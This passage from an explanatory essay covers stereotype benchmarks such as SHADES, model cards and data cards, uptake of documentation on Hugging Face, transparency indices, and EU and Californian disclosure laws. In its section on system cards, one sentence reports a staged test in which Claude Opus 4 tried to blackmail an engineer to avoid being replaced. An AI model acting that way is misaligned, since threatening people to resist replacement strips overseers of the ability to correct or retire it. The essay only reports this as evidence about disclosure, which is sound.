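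Defenders of measurement can answer that it guides scrutiny rather than replacing it. No one can inspect 20,000 labels by hand, but a small team can inspect the 100 most skewed and decide which ones matter for its product. I see no flaw in this reply as long as someone inspects those labels, but a measurement tool doesn't ensure that anyone will.

Some evidence suggests that measurable properties of data affect results. In *Benchmark Transparency*, Kovatchev and Lease (2024) scored the questions in two language benchmarks on six properties and checked how the performance of 135 models changed as each property increased. On SQuAD, a reading test, models' scores typically varied by 12.5 points (out of 100) with the difficulty of the questions and by only 1.8 with their length. Changing the scoring rule moved scores by 2.8 points. But Kovatchev and Lease used other language models to estimate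 difficulty, so it is unsurprising that models did worse on the questions rated hard. They also studied test data and accuracy, so they did not test whether properties of training data lead to harm.

### Measuring stereotypes in models

Mitchell's later work goes a step further by testing models themselves. *SHADES* (Mitchell, Al-Ali and colleagues, 2025) compiles 304 stereotypes that people recognise in 37 countries and regions, and translates them into 16 languages. For the project, which grew out of BigScience, 43 native and fluent speakers wrote down stereotypes they knew from places where they had lived, and marked which of the others' examples people there also recognised. Earlier tests were mostly in English or translated from it, and so missed prejudices that English speakers don't share. The team applied Mitchell's views on data rights to its own work. Contributors consented and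 received credit as authors, and users must agree never to train a language model on the dataset.

Each stereotype has a nearly identical partner sentence that does not express a stereotype. The team gave a model the opening words that the two sentences share and compared the probabilities it assigned to the rest of each, averaging the logarithms over the tokens (words or parts of words) that differ. If a model gave "girls" a probability of 3% and "boys" 2% after "nail polish is for", the pair would score 0.41. Any score above zero indicates a bias towards the stereotype. "Nail polish is for girls" was among the highest-scoring sentences for both Qwen2, a Chinese model family, and Meta's Llama 3. The highest average the team reports for gender, 0.43, came from the largest Qwen2 model on Chinese stereotypes about women and girls. Scores differed significantly between almost every pair of languages.

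Unlike nPMI, this score does not adjust for how common each word is, so a model may give "girls" a higher probability partly because the word appeared more often in its training data. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that a high probability does not always indicate bias. A model should assign a high probability to a proverb that appears many times in its training data, and "Thinness is regarded as a beauty standard" accurately describes a prejudice.

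They also asked five models trained for conversation yes-or-no questions. When asked whether a statement reflected a stereotype, only Aya-101, a multilingual model, answered yes most of the time. When asked whether they agreed with the statements, the models often answered yes in Chinese, Spanish and Brazilian Portuguese and no in Dutch, French, German and Russian. But Aya-101 and BLOOMZ, a version of BLOOM, often answered no both when asked whether they agreed and when asked whether they disagreed. These answers may reflect a tendency to reply "no" more than they reflect bias. All these models are small and old by 2026 standards, so the results are better evidence that bias varies by language than of how current systems behave.

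Other researchers have since reused the dataset or tried different designs. *The Missing Minimal Pair* (2026) could use only 158 to 194 of the 304 stereotypes in each of four languages, because its method requires sentences in which one group can replace another without further changes. *From Language to Country to Valence* (2026) avoids translation by drawing 12,000 items from Reddit posts in four languages. The posts keep local wording, but they differ in content, so the comparisons can't isolate the effect of language. *StereoTales* (2026) has 23 models, including leading commercial ones, write stories in ten languages, which is closer to ordinary use than choosing between two sentences. But its human raters were all in the UK and might miss what a stereotype means elsewhere. Indirect tests remain useful because models that look unbiased when questioned openly can still hold biased associations,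 as *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) notes from earlier research.

A central concern of *Rigor in AI* (Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with Mitchell among its ten authors, is whether such tests measure what their makers claim. The paper argues that AI researchers equate rigour with correct mathematics, large benchmarks and many comparisons. It adds five requirements: sound background knowledge, openness about values, clear concepts, full reporting, and conclusions that the evidence supports. For a stereotype test, this would mean defining "bias" before choosing a formula, and showing that a high score predicts something people would recognise as biased.

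Olteanu and colleagues give the example of software that claims to detect criminality from faces. Better statistics can't fix it, because it is based on the assumption that looks reveal character. Mitchell had told Muller about researchers who claimed that a certain angle around the mouth was smaller in criminals. When she examined the geometry, she realised that the angle measured whether a person was smiling. Olteanu and colleagues offer questions that could expose such a mistake early, but they report no experiment on whether asking them improves research.

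## Documentation: model cards and data cards

At Google, Mitchell tried to work out how to test a model's fairness rigorously, but few of her colleagues took up the idea. She told Muller that the way forward came from Gebru, who had worked as an engineer at Apple and thought it crazy that datasets, unlike hardware, came without specifications. Gebru proposed "datasheets for datasets", documents that record where a dataset came from, what it contains and what it is suitable for.

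Mitchell saw that a similar document could get fairness testing done. People in technology companies care about launches, so if a team had to produce a document about its model and this counted as a launch, engineers would have a reason to run the tests needed for it. She chose the name "model card" because it was short and general enough to last. People took her more seriously after she and her colleagues published a paper on the idea.

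### What goes into a model card

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), Mitchell, Wu and colleagues describe a card of one or two pages with nine sections. As an example, they wrote one for a smile-detection model that they trained and tested on CelebA, a public dataset of celebrity photographs.

| Section | Contents | The smile detector's card |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type, licence, contact | Researchers at Google and the University of Toronto, 2018, version 1 |
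| Intended use | Uses and users the developers had in mind, and uses to avoid | Adding cartoon smiles to photographs; not for detecting emotion |
| Factors | Groups, equipment and surroundings that may affect performance | Gender and age tested; skin type, camera and lighting also relevant |
| Metrics | Measures of performance and the reasons for choosing them | Four error rates, with margins of uncertainty |
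| Evaluation data | Test data and the reasons for choosing it | CelebA's test images |
| Training data | The same details, where the developer can share them | CelebA's training images |
| Quantitative analyses | Results for each group and for combinations of groups | Faces wrongly labelled as smiling were most often a problem for older men |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, possible harms, steps to reduce them | Faces of public figures only |
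| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining gaps and further tests | No results by race or skin type |

In the section on training data, Mitchell and colleagues accept that the data may be proprietary, and in that case they ask only for basic details, such as how it is distributed across groups. This presumably made cards easier for companies to accept, but it also let developers leave out the information that people need to contest the use of their data.

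### Errors that an average hides

Mitchell and colleagues emphasize disaggregated evaluation most, which means reporting a model's errors separately for each group of people or condition, as well as the overall average. For example, software might check photographs of 1,000 people with the same skin disease and miss it in 18 of the 900 people with light skin (2%) and 20 of the 100 people with dark skin (20%). The average error rate would be 3.8%. A hospital that sees only this average may well buy the software without knowing that it is ten times as likely to miss the disease in a patient with dark skin.

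Results for combinations of groups can reveal more than results for each group alone. Mitchell and colleagues cite a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors, in which Emma DeGraffenreid said the company discriminated against black women. The judges reasoned that it could not have, because it hired many women as secretaries and many black people in its factories. But the secretaries were white and the factory workers were men. Separate error rates for women and for black people can similarly hide a problem that affects black women.

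However, each further division leaves fewer people in each group, which makes the figures less certain. With 20 misses in 100 patients, the true rate probably lies between 13% and 29%, but with 2 misses in 10 it could be from 6% to 51%. Mitchell and colleagues therefore ask developers to publish confidence intervals, and note that test datasets suitable for this kind of evaluation were still uncommon.

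Error rates also depend on a setting called the decision threshold. The skin software gives each photograph a score from 0 to 1, and the hospital refers everyone who scores above the threshold to a doctor. Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 might cut the misses among patients with dark skin from 20 to 8, but raise the false alarms among 1,000 healthy people from 30 to 90. The hospital may accept the extra false alarms, since each one means one more appointment. Mitchell and colleagues point out that interests differ in surveillance, where the people running the system want few misses and the people it watches want few false alarms.

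A printed card usually gives the errors at one threshold. Mitchell wanted interactive cards with a slider, so that readers could see how the errors change with the threshold, and she told Muller that her team had built one. Her example was Amazon's face-analysis software. After critics found that it classified gender far less accurately for black women, Amazon replied that the critics had used the wrong threshold. A police agency that used such a system was then asked about its threshold, and answered that it wasn't using one. Mitchell took this to mean that the police were running the software on its default settings without understanding them. A slider would at least have shown them that they could choose the threshold.

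### Documenting the dataset

In *Data Cards* (2022), Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson describe a format for documenting datasets that they developed with 12 teams at a large technology company over two years. People in their studies complained that documents meant to make AI transparent were opaque because they were dense and assumed too much knowledge. The template covers 31 topics, with questions at three levels of detail. For sensitive attributes such as race or religion, the team first states whether the dataset contains any, then whether it collected them intentionally, and finally why it included them and how that might affect the dataset's use. This order lets readers with little technical knowledge stop after the first answer and experts read on.

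Writing a card sometimes exposed problems. One team had labelled the apparent age of people in 100,000 marked areas of photographs, and stated in its card that nearly 40% of the labels were "unknown". Reviewers could not tell whether this was acceptable. Discussion showed that such levels were fairly typical, and that 30% of the marked areas covered less than 1% of the image, too little to judge someone's age. The team added an explanation and charts to the card.

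That team wrote its card after finishing the dataset, which made the card feel like extra work. Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets*, a paper on the episode's reading list that Mitchell co-wrote, would have developers document the work from the start. They borrow five documents from software engineering and give each a named owner:

- A requirements specification sets out who needs the data, for what purpose, and whether data is the right solution at all.
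- A design document explains how the team will meet those requirements and which alternatives it considered.
- An implementation diary records decisions and surprises as they happen, much as programmers leave comments in their code.
- A testing report covers whether the dataset meets its requirements and what harm a hostile tester could find in it.
- A maintenance plan names the people who will correct errors and update the data. Its list of roles includes a "data contester", so objections become part of routine upkeep.

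Hutchinson and colleagues advise teams to treat a dataset as "guilty until proven innocent". They add that a team should not create a dataset if it can neither maintain it nor accept the risk of leaving it unmaintained. This advice suits a hospital that commissions images for a known purpose. It fits language models less well, because their developers gather text for uses that nobody has thought of yet, so a requirements specification would rule out very little. The five documents they propose are also a lot to ask of engineers who resist writing a two-page card.

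### Letting software fill in the card

Mitchell wanted to address that resistance through automation. She told Muller that she wanted most of a card to come from the model's specifications or from a developer's answers to a few questions. TWIML describes her work on model cards and data cards as a way to lower the barrier to developing and sharing data responsibly.

A card is partly meant to make its writers think. In one of Pushkarna's case studies, a team spent about 20 hours documenting a set of biographies. The work made them reconsider how they had selected the data, which delayed the project but led to a more deliberate design. Other teams copied finished cards from similar datasets, and copied the wrong answers along with the right ones. Readers also objected strongly to automating any answer that gave assumptions or reasons.

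But people leave out much that software would include. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) found that only 639 of 32,111 model cards on Hugging Face had a section on environmental impact, and that model-building tools had apparently written 542 of those. Pushkarna and colleagues also found that software can be more accurate than people at filling in statistics, which would include the data measurements Mitchell was developing. It makes sense for software to fill in what it can count and for people to explain their choices and the risks. Even then, a card full of automatic figures may look finished before anyone has written those explanations.

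### Did documentation become normal?

In October 2021, Mitchell told Tech Brew that she wanted documentation to be the norm within a year. She was encouraged that Facebook, Salesforce, Nvidia, OpenAI and others had started to use model cards or something like them. Liang and colleagues collected data on Hugging Face about a year later, on 1 October 2022. About 43% of the 74,970 models there had a card, but those models accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

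The contents of the cards were further from what she wanted. About 74% had a section on training, but only 17% had one on limitations and 15% one on evaluation. Liang's team found sections by searching for keywords, so it may have missed some. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had a section on limitations and 47% one on evaluation. But evaluation sections tended to give results for the whole test set, without the breakdown by group that Mitchell invented the card to provide.

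Lack of time is a poor excuse for leaving a model undocumented. A Hugging Face employee on Liang's team wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. Downloads then rose moderately relative to similar models, although the team tracked them for only three weeks. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) later reported that, of 100 Hugging Face cards, over 90% included evaluation metrics and roughly 60% listed out-of-scope uses. The two studies' samples differ too much to show whether documentation improved.

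Large companies have become less open. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers on 100 indicators. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just over 40 in 2025. Part of the fall is due to changes in the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own page, explains that the researchers made several indicators harder to meet and added four companies. But some developers also stopped disclosing information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Training data was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least.

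IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The top three companies all sell mainly to other businesses, which probably ask more questions before they buy than consumers do. If so, Mitchell was right that documentation depends on incentives.

The leading developers now publish "system cards", which can run to more than 100 pages and concentrate on dangerous capabilities and misbehaviour. Some of the contents are unflattering, such as the staged test in Anthropic's May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, in which the model tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. But Wan and colleagues found that companies often gave too little detail for outsiders to repeat their tests, and that none adequately disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* adds that developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) rarely report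 results on benchmarks for responsible AI. System cards have moved away from Mitchell's original concern partly because a general-purpose chatbot has no single error rate to break down by group.

Until recently, developers also decided whether and when to publish documentation. In March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks before its model card. The following month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model.

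### What the law requires

Besides a policy on copyright opt-outs, the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to prepare technical documentation for regulators and to inform companies that build products on their models. Developers must also publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training data. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. Under its template for the summary, developers list their main sources, including the websites that supplied the most text. The Kenyan nurse who wanted her forum post removed might find the forum's name in such a summary, but she could not tell from it whether the developer had used her post.

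California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers generative AI systems released since 2022, with exemptions for uses such as national security. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the current text in *California AB-1170, SEC. 35* (2025). The law lists twelve items to disclose, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, and whether they include copyrighted material or personal information. Sharron, Agarwal and Fattal (2026) note in *Exploring California's Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* that the law also covers companies that substantially modify someone else's model.

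California's AB 2013 requires only a "high-level summary" of training data. According to Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025), the law neither defines that phrase nor provides a way to enforce compliance, though Sharron and colleagues think the state's Unfair Competition Law might be used to enforce it. According to Orr's *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (2026), OpenAI's disclosure lists public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data, but copyright holders cannot tell from it whether their work is included. xAI challenged the law, arguing that it forces the company to reveal trade secrets and compels speech. A federal court rejected the challenge in March 2026, and xAI is appealing.

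Another Californian law, SB 53, comes closest to Mitchell's idea of a document that a team must produce in order to launch. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must publish a report by the time it releases such a model, stating the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Developers may publish all this in a "system card or model card".

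SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A developer can therefore comply without testing whether its model works equally well for different groups. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a similar focus. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

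### Developers describing themselves

Under all these arrangements, developers write their own documentation. Mitchell and colleagues conceded in 2018 that a model card's usefulness and accuracy depend on its creator's integrity, and they doubted that standards would soon be strict enough to prevent misleading cards.

Orr also argues that a list of what a dataset contains does not explain why the developer chose it. This criticism would apply even if every developer were honest. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, for instance, all run software that collects web pages, but outsiders don't know what determines which pages it collects first. Orr adds that documentation written afterwards makes a messy series of decisions look tidy, which hides the points at which someone could have objected. The diary that Hutchinson and colleagues proposed would help, because its writers record their reasons at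 the time. The EU requires developers to explain their key design choices in documentation for regulators, but the public does not see it.

Mitchell and colleagues anticipated the point about integrity. They presented cards as one tool to use alongside outside audits, adversarial testing and user feedback. Outsiders can check a claim once it is published. Their second example was a card for software that scores how "toxic" a comment is. It showed that the first version had performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", as some users had already found, and that a later version did much better. SB 53 strengthens their case by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, though it excuses those that a developer made reasonably and in good faith.

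Training data is much harder to check because outsiders seldom have access to it. The details of Anthropic's library of pirated books came out only through a lawsuit.
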